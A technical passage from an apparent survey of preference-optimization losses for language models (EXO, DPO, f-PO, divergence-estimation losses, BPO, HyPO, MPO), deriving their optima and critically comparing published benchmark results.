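q_r(i) = exp(r(y_i)/β_r) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β_r),

where ℓ is the log-ratio. The loss is the reverse KL between the lists, E[KL(q_π‖q_r)].

The two coefficients divide the regularization between the policy and the reward, with β_π·β_r = β. Setting β_π = 1 and β_r = β corresponds to RLHF, while β_π = β and β_r = 1 corresponds to DPO. In the RLHF setting, q_π weights each response by π(y)/π_ref(y), so the weighted average over reference samples estimates an average over the policy. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the need for Z.

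Ji and colleagues prove that as K goes to infinity, the gradient of the EXO loss approaches −1/β_r times the gradient of the KL-regularized objective. This holds for every policy, even when the policy class does not contain π*. For other settings of the coefficients, the theorem applies to a generalized objective that replaces π with the normalized product π^(β_π)·π_ref^(1−β_π).

A companion theorem covers DPO. Ji and colleagues extend its loss to K responses by using the reward shares as soft labels:

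E[−Σ_i q_r(i)·log q_π(i)].

This loss equals KL(q_r‖q_π) plus a term that does not depend on the policy. Its gradient approaches that of the forward KL as K grows, and the loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss when there are two responses and a single label.

The table shows how the two losses push the log-ratios at the start of training when the list contains each of the three responses above once. Each push is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to β_π·ℓ(y_i), with β_r = 1.

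| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy share | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reward share | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Push under EXO | 0 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Push under DPO's K-response form | −0.09 | +0.33 | −0.24 |

EXO's initial push on a response is proportional to its reward minus the list's average, so one extreme reward can dominate. If the third response had a reward of −20, EXO's push on it would be −5, while DPO's would be −0.33. Later in training, EXO's push also contains the factor q_π(i), so it shrinks toward zero for responses whose q_π(i) is near zero, even if their reward share q_r(i) is high. DPO's push is always q_r(i) − q_π(i), which stays large for those responses. This difference produces EXO's mode-seeking behaviour and DPO's mode-covering behaviour during training.

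Ji and colleagues prefer the reverse KL because a generated response should have high probability under π*. They acknowledge that this makes an accurate reward model more important, since EXO and PPO concentrate on the responses that the reward model scores highest.

### Optima with few responses

The gradient theorems require K to go to infinity, but π* can be the optimum even at K = 2. If the rewards are known and the policy can take any form, setting β·ℓ(y) equal to r(y) plus a constant makes the two shares equal in every list, which minimizes both losses.

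Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, independently derived DPO's K-response form from the task of identifying which one of K responses came from π*, when the others came from the reference policy. The probability that a given response came from π* is its reward share. Chen and colleagues prove that π* is optimal for any K above 1. Their theorem uses the true Z, which they estimate from the K responses in practice, but the argument from equal shares also covers the practical loss.

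When the policy cannot represent π*, the optimum depends on K. With the one-parameter policy, minimizing the forward KL gives the second response a probability of 0.57. DPO trained on all pairs equally often, which is the K-response loss with K = 2, gives it 0.48, as shown earlier. Ordinary DPO is therefore not a forward-KL method in general, although its K-response form becomes one as K goes to infinity.

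### f-PO and its reversed names

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, replace the KL divergence with any f-divergence. Since f already stands for GPO's function of the margin, write h for the convex function that defines the divergence, with h(1) = 0:

D_h(p‖q) = E_{y∼q}[h(p(y)/q(y))].

f-PO minimizes D_h(π̂‖π̂*), where π̂ is proportional to π^β·π_ref^(1−β) and π̂* is proportional to π_ref·exp(r). Here β is an exponent on the policy, as in EXO with β_π = β and β_r = 1. The two distributions are equal exactly when π = π*, so β has its usual effect on the optimum.

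Away from the optimum, the exponent changes which policies count as close to π*. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, π* answers A almost every time. The reverse KL from π* is 6.2 for the uniform reference policy and about one millionth for a policy that always answers A. But π̂* gives A a probability of only 0.8, and once the exponent is applied, both policies have a reverse KL of 0.223 from π̂*. At small β, f-PO therefore minimizes a quantity that is zero when π = π* but is otherwise quite different from the distance between π and π*.

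With K sampled responses, the loss is

E[Σ_i q_r(i)·h(q_π(i)/q_r(i))].

(The paper's formula omits the sum over i.) Two choices of h recover the earlier methods, but Han and colleagues reverse the usual names because they put the trained policy first in D_h.

| h(u) | Divergence in the limit at β = 1 | Usual name | Name in f-PO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log u | KL(π*‖π) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | DPO |
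| u·log u | KL(π‖π*) | Reverse KL | Forward KL | EXO |

The paper has a footnote warning about the reversal, but its related-work section uses the usual name for EXO, so "reverse KL" refers to both methods in the same paper. It is therefore safer to identify each method by the divergence it minimizes than by that divergence's name.

Other choices of h include the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the squared Hellinger distance and the α-divergence. The α-divergence varies continuously from the EXO case at α = 0 to the DPO case at α = 1.

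Most preference data have two responses per prompt and no reward scores. For these data, Han and colleagues set the reward shares to 1 − ε for the preferred response and ε for the rejected one, as Ji and colleagues do for EXO. EXO needs ε > 0 because its divergence would be infinite if the rejected response's share were zero. With h(u) = −log u, the loss becomes the DPO loss as ε goes to zero, and for positive ε it is the label-smoothed DPO loss plus a constant.

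As shown earlier, a language model is always optimal for its own implicit reward, though that reward may fit the raters' choices poorly before training has converged. This answers another objection from Han and colleagues, that DPO's formula for the reward is guaranteed only when the policy is optimal.

### Probability outside the sampled list

Han and colleagues prove that their K-response loss equals the intended f-divergence as K goes to infinity. Its average does not equal that divergence at every K, so the loss is not an unbiased estimate, although they call the objective unbiased.

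The error can be large, as in the earlier three-response example, where the probability of C rises from 0.01 to 0.99. If all rewards are equal, π* is the reference, and the policy's reverse KL from π* is 4.5. The table gives this policy's average EXO loss at β = 1, with all responses sampled from the reference.

| Responses per list, K | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 2.6 |
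| Limit as K → ∞ | 4.5 |

Most short lists contain only A and B, whose log-ratios are equal, so the loss on those lists is zero. When rewards are equal, the loss on a list that includes C is at most log K, or about 2.1 for K = 8. If a fixed dataset never includes C, the loss is zero for every K. The shares, like the margin of a pair, stay the same when the probabilities of all the listed responses are scaled equally.

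The limit theorems also require the responses to come from π_ref. If they come from another distribution μ, then as K grows the loss compares distributions proportional to μ·(π/π_ref)^(β_π) and μ·exp(r/β_r). An exact match still gives π* if μ covers every response, but if the policy class is too restricted to match exactly, μ affects which policy minimizes the loss. When no separate fine-tuning data are available, Ji and colleagues fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses to narrow the gap between π_ref and μ.

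Chen and colleagues blame the focus on relative likelihood for the falling probability of preferred responses under DPO. Their alternative, NCA, classifies one response at a time as coming from π* or the reference. Its loss for a list is

−Σ_i [q_r(i)·log σ(β·ℓ(y_i)) + (1/K)·log σ(−β·ℓ(y_i))].

The NCA loss depends on each log-ratio separately, so adding the same constant to every log-ratio in a list changes the loss. On a list containing A and B with equal rewards and β = 1, the loss is 1.39 at the reference and 4.62 at the policy that mostly answers C. Minimizing the NCA loss therefore discourages drift toward C, even though C is not in the training data.

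### Four uses of a convex function

Several preference methods use convex functions and are easy to confuse, partly because papers usually call the function f. GPO applies it to the margin, while f-PO applies it to the ratio between the policy and its target. Han and colleagues note that f-DPO, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies f-divergences only to the penalty against the reference policy.

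Changing that penalty changes the optimal policy. Maximizing E_π[r] − β·D_h(π‖π_ref) gives π(y) = π_ref(y)·(h')^(−1)((r(y) − λ)/β) wherever π is positive, with λ chosen so the probabilities sum to one. For h(u) = u·log u, this is the usual π*. For h(u) = −log u, the optimal policy in the two-response example at β = 1 assigns A a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.80.

A more recent line of work uses a convex function to estimate how far apart the preferred and rejected responses are.

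| Use | What the function is applied to | What changing the function affects |
|---|---|---|
| GPO | The scaled margin βρ | The target margin for each preference probability |
| f-DPO | π/π_ref | The optimal policy of the regularized objective |
| f-PO | π̂/π̂* | Which approximation is best when the policy cannot match π* |
| Divergence estimation | The ratio of a response's frequency among preferred responses to its frequency among rejected ones | The divergence that the loss estimates, and sometimes the optimal policy |

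With two responses and fixed ε, an f-PO loss depends on the policy only through βρ, so it also has the form of a GPO loss, though it may not be convex.

### Losses that estimate a divergence in the data

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, consider the distribution of preferred responses, D⁺, and that of rejected responses, D⁻. Any f-divergence between them is the largest value of

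E_{D⁺}[T(y)] − E_{D⁻}[h*(T(y))]

over functions T, where h*(t) = sup_u [t·u − h(u)] is the convex conjugate of h. Haldar and colleagues replace T with an increasing function g of the implicit reward s(y) = β·ℓ(y) and minimize the negative of this expression. If s can take whatever values the maximum requires, the minimum loss is −D_h(D⁺‖D⁻). (The 2025 paper omits this minus sign in its general formula.)

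KTO and BCO, two existing methods that train on individual responses labelled good or bad, fit this description. Haldar and colleagues add KLDO, whose loss is −E_{D⁺}[s] + log E_{D⁻}[e^s]. In the two-response example, the ratio R(y) = D⁺(y)/D⁻(y) is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for response A and 1/4 for response B.

| Loss | Divergence | Optimal policy | Probability of A at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Total variation | All probability on responses with R > 1 | 1.00 |
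| BCO | Jensen-Shannon | Proportional to π_ref·R^(1/β) | 0.94 |
| KLDO | KL(D⁺‖D⁻) | Proportional to π_ref·R^(1/β) | 0.94 |

DPO's optimal policy assigns A a probability of 0.80 on the same data, so none of these losses leads to the π* of the Bradley-Terry reward. Haldar and colleagues state that all of these methods return to the reference policy as β grows. But their formula for KTO gives responses infinite or zero weight at every finite β, which contradicts this claim.

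The policy's probabilities must sum to one, so s cannot be an arbitrary function. This does not affect KLDO, because adding a constant to s does not change its loss. KTO and BCO subtract a reference constant from s, and the table assumes that this constant can take whatever value the optimum requires. Other losses in the family can miss the predicted optimum. For example, the loss E_{D⁺}[e^(−s)] + E_{D⁻}[s], which estimates KL(D⁻‖D⁺), should also give A a probability of 0.94, but its minimum is at 0.88. This matters less in real datasets, because the probabilities of unseen responses can adjust to make the total one.

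Haldar and colleagues do not match DPO to a known divergence. They prove only that its minimum loss is at least some negative multiple of the total variation distance, which is trivial because the DPO loss is never negative. However, their definition draws the preferred and rejected responses independently, and this does lead to a known divergence. The loss is then smallest when s equals log R plus a constant, the same solution as for BCO and KLDO, and its minimum is log 2 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pair (preferred, rejected) and the same pair in reverse order. The two responses in a real comparison are not drawn independently, which is why DPO gives A 0.80 in the example. Shuffling the rejected responses among pairs would raise this to 0.94.

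Haldar and colleagues tested the four losses on safety training. The preferred responses refused harmful requests and complied with harmless ones, while the rejected responses did the opposite. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts in the AdvBench benchmark that drew an undesired response.

| Model | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 6.2 | 13.3 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
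| Llama2-7B | 21.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7 | 40.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

One proposed explanation for DPO's weak results is that its divergence stops growing once the two distributions are well separated. But BCO and KLDO have the same optimal policy, so their differences must come from training. Refusals and compliant answers hardly overlap, so R is nearly infinite or zero and these losses have no useful finite optimum. On ordinary preference data, where both responses to a harmless request comply, DPO had the lowest rate of the four on Llama3.2-1B (8.8%, against 9.8% to 32.1% for the others).

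Two later papers extend the approach beyond pairs. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, replacing preferred and rejected responses with above-average and below-average responses from the current policy. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) applies it to ranked lists, with a loss that reduces to the pairwise loss for lists of two. The second paper proves that the optimal policy is guaranteed to rank responses correctly only if β is small enough to overcome any opposite ranking in the reference. Similarly, the KL-regularized optimum can keep the reference's wrong ranking when β is large.

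## What the pairwise divergence losses optimize, and how they performed

The theorems that relate EXO and f-PO to the optimal policy π* assume a known reward, and some also require many responses per prompt. When each pair has a single label, the choice of divergence changes the target policy, even if the model can represent every distribution.

### The optimum when raters disagree

With two responses, EXO compares the policy's share for the preferred response, σ(βρ), with a label share of 1 − ε. Ji and colleagues set ε to 0.001 in all their experiments on preference pairs. They do not work out where the loss is smallest when raters disagree.

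As before, raters prefer A to B with probability p, and m is β times A's log-ratio minus B's. For a rater who chose A, the EXO loss is

σ(m)·log(σ(m)/(1 − ε)) + σ(−m)·log(σ(−m)/ε).

For a rater who chose B, 1 − ε and ε change places. Write L for log((1 − ε)/ε). Averaging over the raters and differentiating with respect to m gives the slope

σ(m)·σ(−m)·[m − (2p − 1)·L].

The first two factors are always positive, so the only minimum is at

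βρ* = (2p − 1)·log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is IPO's target multiplied by L. DPO with the same smoothed labels has its minimum at the log-odds of the smoothed preference rate, p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. The table gives the targets for βρ.

| Loss | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no smoothing | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 | unbounded |
| DPO, ε = 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 3.90 | 4.60 |
| EXO, ε = 0.01 | 0.92 | 2.76 | 4.50 | 4.60 |
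| DPO, ε = 0.001 | 0.40 | 1.38 | 4.50 | 6.91 |
| EXO, ε = 0.001 | 1.38 | 4.14 | 6.77 | 6.91 |

The two losses average conflicting labels differently. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, each label gives A a share of either 0.99 or 0.01. DPO's optimum is the ordinary average of these shares, 0.794. EXO's optimum is their geometric average, rescaled so that A's and B's shares sum to one, which gives A 0.94. In the earlier two-response example with β = 1 and a uniform reference, EXO would therefore answer A 94% of the time, compared with 80% for π*.

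A small ε has little effect in DPO unless raters are nearly unanimous, but in EXO ε is a regularization setting, because the target grows without limit as ε shrinks, even for a slim majority. At ε = 0.001, EXO's target for a 60% majority equals DPO's target for an 80% majority. The difference comes from using hard labels. If a calibrated reward model supplied the true preference probabilities as soft labels, both losses would have their minimum at the log-odds of those probabilities.

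The same β therefore gives different initial regularization in EXO and DPO. For a single label, EXO's slope at the reference policy is −L/4 and its curvature is 1/4, so its relative strength κ is 1/L. EXO with coefficient β matches IPO with coefficient β/L both near the reference and at the target. DPO with coefficient β initially matches IPO with coefficient β/2. For the same initial regularization, EXO therefore needs a β that is L/2 times DPO's, or about 3.5 times at ε = 0.001. The two β values would be equal at an ε of about 0.12.

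EXO resembles IPO only near the minimum. IPO's slope grows with the distance from its target, while EXO's contains the factor σ(m)·σ(−m), which shrinks quickly as m moves away from zero in either direction. With ε = 0.001, EXO's slope at βρ = −5 is less than 5% of its size at the reference policy, whereas DPO's almost doubles. Like the Savage loss, EXO does little to correct pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. It also pulls a margin back only weakly once the margin has passed its target.

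### Targets for other divergences

The same calculation works for any f-PO loss. For the α-divergence, the target is

βρ* = (1/α)·log([p(1 − ε)^α + (1 − p)ε^α] / [pε^α + (1 − p)(1 − ε)^α]).

The target is the same as DPO's at α = 1 and becomes EXO's as α approaches zero. For α between 0 and 1, the log-odds are multiplied by 1/α as ε goes to zero, so α = 0.5 doubles DPO's target margins.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Jeffrey divergence, which is the sum of the forward and reverse KL, also have larger targets than DPO. At p = 0.8 and ε = 0.001, their targets are 2.71 and 2.46, which correspond to preference probabilities of 0.94 and 0.92. Han and colleagues present the choice of divergence as a principled way to control how the policy approximates π*. On paired data without reward scores, that choice also changes how far the loss pushes the policy from the reference.

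### The objection to simplified f-PO

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection in general terms. The full version of f-PO keeps π* as its optimum, but the optimum of the simplified version for preference pairs depends on the divergence and generally does not reproduce the raters' true preference probabilities.

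Their example uses the Jeffrey divergence. They write the loss as (M − 1)·log M, where M = σ(βρ) is the policy's predicted preference probability. This equals −log M^(1−M), and they treat M^(1−M) as the probability of the observed label. Maximum likelihood would then set M^(1−M), rather than M, equal to p.

The argument has a gap, because the values for the two possible labels do not sum to one (at M = 0.5, each is 0.71). Minimizing the loss directly still confirms the conclusion, since at p = 0.8 the minimum is at M = 0.69.

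The formula also leaves out label smoothing, which reverses the direction of the error. The pairwise loss of Han and colleagues has a second term, ε·h(σ(−βρ)/ε), where h is the convex function that defines the divergence. As ε goes to zero, this term vanishes for DPO's h but grows without limit for Jeffrey's. Kim and colleagues use ε = 0.001 when they train f-PO models, and at that value the optimum with the term included is 0.92. In practice, simplified f-PO with the Jeffrey divergence therefore exaggerates the raters' preference instead of understating it.

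A loss with a distorted target can still be usable. All the targets above favour the response that most raters prefer, and IPO's target is not the log-odds either. The distortion matters most to someone who wants the π* of the Bradley-Terry reward, or who compares divergences at a fixed β and attributes every difference to the divergence.

### Bregman preference optimization

As an alternative, Kim and colleagues propose Bregman preference optimization (BPO), which varies the loss without changing its optimum. For a labelled pair, the data ratio is the probability that raters prefer y_l divided by the probability that they prefer y_w, and the model ratio is R = e^(−βρ). The two ratios are equal exactly when βρ is the log-odds that raters prefer y_w to y_l.

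A Bregman divergence measures the gap between the ratios. It takes a strictly convex function φ, draws its tangent at the model ratio and measures how far φ lies above that line at the data ratio. The gap is zero only when the ratios are equal. The data ratio is unknown, since a dataset contains labels and not probabilities. But it appears in only one term that depends on the policy, and averaging that term over the data gives the same result as swapping the winner and the loser in each pair. The loss becomes

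E_μ[φ'(R)·R − φ(R) − φ'(1/R)],

which needs no reward model or normalizing constant. One choice of φ gives DPO. Others correspond to established methods for estimating the ratio of two probability distributions.

The theorem that BPO's optimum is π* assumes an unrestricted policy and full coverage, as does the equivalence argument for DPO. The theorem also excludes unanimous pairs.

BPO is also a GPO loss, because it depends on the policy only through βρ. If f is its function of the margin, then

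f'(−z) = e^z·f'(z).

This condition puts the target at the log-odds for every p. Differentiating it at zero gives κ = 1/2, so every smooth loss in the family also starts with DPO's relative strength. The Savage loss satisfies the condition too. Losses with different φ therefore match near the reference and at the target, and differ only in how much weight they give each pair in between.

The version that Kim and colleagues recommend, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), has the slope

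−¼·(e^(λβρ) + e^(−(λ+1)βρ)),

where λ is a setting. If λ is positive, the push on a correctly ranked pair eventually grows as its margin grows. At λ = −0.5, the value in their summarization and benchmark experiments, the loss simplifies to e^(−βρ/2). This is the exponential loss from the GPO family with β halved.

Their training code also prevents R from falling below a minimum, which is 0.01 in the dialogue experiments. Ordinary clipping makes the loss flat beyond that point, so training on a pair stops at βρ = log 100, a margin of 46 at β = 0.1. The clipped loss therefore has a stopping point for unanimous pairs, like the hinge but unlike the DPO baseline.

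### Mode-seeking and its premises

Ji and colleagues attribute EXO's advantage over DPO to the direction of the KL divergence. In their view, DPO's mode-covering forward KL can give too much probability to poor responses. They accept that the forward KL can preserve more diversity, but think this is worthwhile only if the additional responses are good.

The explanation requires that the policy be unable to represent π*. Their theoretical reason is that a language model chooses one token at a time, whereas π* weights each complete response by its reward. They cite an earlier proof that autoregressive models cannot capture every distribution defined this way, but the proof does not show how far a large model falls short of π* in an ordinary preference task.

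Their empirical evidence comes from film reviews. For each of seven prompts, they drew 256 continuations from the fine-tuned model and estimated how much EXO, DPO and π* would reweight them. EXO followed π* closely on continuations that were likely under the fine-tuned model, while DPO gave too much weight to unlikely ones.

These plots are consistent with mode-seeking, but limited capacity is not the only possible cause. EXO and DPO used the same β, and EXO's initial slope was about 3.5 times DPO's. When labels conflict, EXO's optimal policy is also more concentrated than π*, even with unlimited capacity. Unlike DPO, EXO also gives little weight during training to pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong.

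Covering π* also doesn't guarantee varied answers. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, π* gives the less popular answer a probability of one in a million. A forward-KL method that matched this target would be just as repetitive as a reverse-KL method. If the aim is to keep several good answers, a larger β or a different reward may matter more than the direction of the divergence.

### EXO's results

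Ji and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on the same film-review task as Rafailov and colleagues, again with GPT-2 Large. They plotted the true reward against KL divergence from the fine-tuned model for successive checkpoints, measured on 512 test prompts. EXO had a higher reward than DPO at the same KL when trained on preference pairs. Comparing at equal KL removes much of the problem with β, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of final models.

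Ji and colleagues also trained models with both losses on lists of K responses scored by a learned reward model. EXO's results began to converge as K rose from 4 to 8. DPO's K-response form improved on pairwise DPO at K = 4 but got worse at K = 8. They interpret the decline as a sign of mean-seeking, which fits their theorem that this form approaches the forward KL as K grows.

In the experiments on human preferences, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model's output or to the chosen response in the dataset.

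| Method | TL;DR, against SFT | TL;DR, against preferred | Dialogue, against SFT | Dialogue, against preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, preference pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO, preference pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| PPO, reward model | 77.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 52.0 |
| DPO, reward model and K = 4 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| EXO, reward model and K = 4 | 88.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
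| Best of 128 samples, reward model | 83.5 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 63.0 |

GPT-4 judged 100 prompts per comparison, so each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points. EXO's lead of 26 points over DPO on TL;DR is far too large to be noise.

Ji and colleagues describe identical hyperparameters as a fair comparison, but the losses in the first two rows are not equally regularized. Both methods used β = 0.5, and at this value EXO with ε = 0.001 initially behaves like DPO with β = 0.14. For raters who agree 80% of the time, EXO's target margin is 8.3 and DPO's is 2.8. Rafailov and colleagues had also used 0.5 for summarization, but their default was 0.1. To support their settings, Ji and colleagues report a search that covers only EXO, trained with a reward model on the dialogue task. Some of DPO's deficit may therefore come from a β that kept it too close to the reference model.

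The rows with a reward model give a cleaner comparison of EXO and DPO because both losses use the same soft labels, so an unrestricted policy would have the same optimum under either. EXO still led DPO by 18.5 points on TL;DR and 8 on dialogue, both measured against the SFT model. Differences in training speed could contribute to this, though Ji and colleagues report that both methods converged within one pass over the data. PPO also used the reward model, so these rows are the right ones for comparing it with EXO. EXO led PPO by 11.5 points on TL;DR and 17 on dialogue.

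Ji and colleagues also tested four combinations of EXO's policy and reward coefficients on the dialogue task, keeping their product at 0.05. Win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4, ranged from 76.5% to 83.5% without a consistent trend, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one combination.

In a larger test, they trained the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM2 on 83,000 human comparisons of answers to instructions. EXO beat the closest competing method by 10% when judged by GPT-4 and by 5% when judged by human raters.

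### An independent comparison of divergences

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on Anthropic-HH, using a Pythia model of the same size but setting β = 0.1 for every loss. The table combines their results with the targets derived above for p = 0.8. Entropy measures how varied a model's responses are. The SFT model's entropy was 3.51.

| Loss | Target βρ* | Win rate against preferred | Win rate against SFT | Entropy |
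|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.39 | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 |
| f-PO, Jeffrey | 2.46 | 51.5 | 68.0 | 2.44 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 2.71 | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.53 |
| f-PO, α-divergence with α = 0.1 | 4.04 | 52.0 | 75.5 | 2.30 |
| EXO | 4.14 | 49.5 | 70.5 | 2.32 |
| BPO, SBA version | 1.39 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.01 |

EXO and DPO have almost the same win rates here, whereas in the earlier dialogue experiment EXO's win rate against the SFT model was 15 points higher than DPO's. A β that suits DPO better would explain the change. The experiments also differ in their prompts, optimizer and sampling temperature, so comparing them cannot establish that β is the cause.

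Every f-PO variant reduced entropy more than DPO did. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the weaker mode coverage of the other divergences. But entropy also falls roughly as the target margin rises, from DPO at one end to the α-divergence and EXO at the other. Since every loss used the same β, the other divergences may have reduced diversity simply by moving the policy further from the reference. Tuning β separately for each loss, or comparing the losses at equal KL, would distinguish between the two explanations.

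The SBA version of BPO did best on both win rates and kept the most entropy of the six. It has the same target as DPO, so a larger target cannot explain its higher win rates. Its different weighting of pairs and its clipping may each explain them. However, its win rate against the preferred responses was 8.5 points higher than DPO's, and with 100 test prompts that lead is not much larger than the uncertainty in the comparison.

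### Benchmark results for f-PO and BPO

Han and colleagues got their best results with the α-divergence. They report a length-controlled win rate of up to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2 after training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. That run replaced the reference-relative margin in the f-PO loss with SimPO's length-normalized score, which has no reference policy, so the link with π* no longer applies.

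SimPO is therefore the right baseline, and the improvement over it is small. The table gives the figures Kim and colleagues collected for that model. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult queries on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, first dataset | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 |
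| f-PO on SimPO's score, first dataset | 45.3 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| DPO, second dataset | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| SimPO, second dataset | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| BPO on SimPO's score, second dataset | 55.9 | 51.5 | 38.0 |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a gain of 0.6 points is within the noise. Changing the dataset raised SimPO's score by 9 points, so DPO's lead over f-PO in the table is not evidence of which loss is better.

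BPO improved on SimPO by 2.2 points in length-controlled win rate and 4.0 points in raw win rate. This run used λ = −0.5, so it replaced SimPO's logistic loss with an exponential one and clipped the ratio at both ends. Kim and colleagues also applied BPO to DPO's reference-relative margin on Mistral 7B, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 19.1%. In that run, the target margins changed only for nearly unanimous pairs.

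## Added terms that constrain the policy beyond the data

Even with reweighted pairs or a different divergence, the loss depends on the compared responses only through their ratios. Several methods therefore add a term to the loss or replace the log-ratio inside it. They take the extra information from the policy's own samples, other text, the preferred responses or a reward model, and each source has its own drawbacks.

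### A KL penalty on the policy's own samples

The most direct remedy restores the KL penalty that the DPO derivation removed. Song and colleagues call this hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) and minimize

L_DPO + λ·KL(π‖π_ref).

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs, and the policy then generates new responses to the same prompts. The code multiplies each new response's log-probability by its log-ratio, treating the log-ratio as a constant. The average gradient of this product is the gradient of the KL divergence. The new responses need no labels, so HyPO requires neither a reward model nor PPO's value network. But the model has to generate text throughout training, which offline methods were designed to avoid. (Yuan and colleagues later used the name HyPO for their unrelated change to DPO's reference margin.)

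The penalty comes from the theory of coverage, where a bounded reward limits the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference. Song and colleagues show that DPO would have RLHF's guarantee under partial coverage if it could exclude every policy beyond that limit. Checking every policy is impossible, so they turn the limit into a penalty and tune λ.

The penalty also weakens the learned preference, because DPO's target margin already reflects a KL penalty. In the earlier two-response example at β = 1, DPO gives A a probability of 0.80. Adding the penalty lowers this to 0.78 with λ = 0.1 and to 0.66 with λ = 1.

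Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summaries, with three runs per method and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO raised the win rate while lowering KL divergence. The higher win rate is the more informative result, because a larger β could also have lowered DPO's KL divergence. HyPO still scored below published results for PPO. The general chat experiments trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO scored 8.09.

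### Replaying other text

The KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over responses from the reference, so developers can collect the samples before training. As with SLiC's supervised term, minimizing it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on those samples. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* replaces the samples with the supervised fine-tuning data, since the reference policy learned to imitate them. Its method, maximum preference optimization (MPO), minimizes

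−E_μ[σ(Δ)] − λ₁·E_SFT[log π(y)] − λ₂·E_pre[log π(y)],

where Δ is the absolute margin log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), and the last two averages are over fine-tuning and pretraining text. The loss needs no reference model in memory.

Even if only 60% of raters prefer A, the average of the first term, −σ(Δ), keeps falling as A's margin grows, so all the regularization has to come from the replayed text. The term's gradient is also close to zero on pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, so training starts with −log σ(Δ), which corrects such pairs faster, and can switch to −σ(Δ) later.

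The experiments fine-tuned Mistral 7B on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and on MetaMathQA, a set of worked mathematics problems. Preference training then used the Anthropic-HH dialogues, which have little to do with either. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and GSM8K and MATH are the mathematics tests.

| Test | Fine-tuned model | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
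| HellaSwag | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| MATH | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 16.0 |

DPO and IPO both lost accuracy, while MPO lost a little on MATH and gained on the other two benchmarks. But MPO's penalty is further training on the data the model learned these skills from, so scores above the fine-tuned model's suggest continued learning rather than closeness to the reference. DPO with the same replayed data would have been a fairer baseline. The results support replay as a way to keep particular skills, but they don't show how the model's behavior changes on text unlike the replayed data. The paper warns that replay can overfit, and it did not test different weights or proportions of replayed text.

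### Preserving a reference that is already good

A penalty on reference samples also comes up in a dispute about what preference training should achieve. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) consider a reference policy that is already optimal on some prompts and poor on others. They want training to improve the policy where it is poor and preserve it where it is optimal. They prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO, IPO and f-DPO, cannot do both under mild assumptions about the labels. These losses start from a margin of zero on every prompt, however good the reference is, and their slope there is nonzero for almost any set of labels.

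The optimal policy they have in mind reproduces the raters' preference probabilities, so that π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)) equals p. To reach it, they propose the loss

−E_μ[log σ(Δ)] + λ·KL(π_ref‖π).

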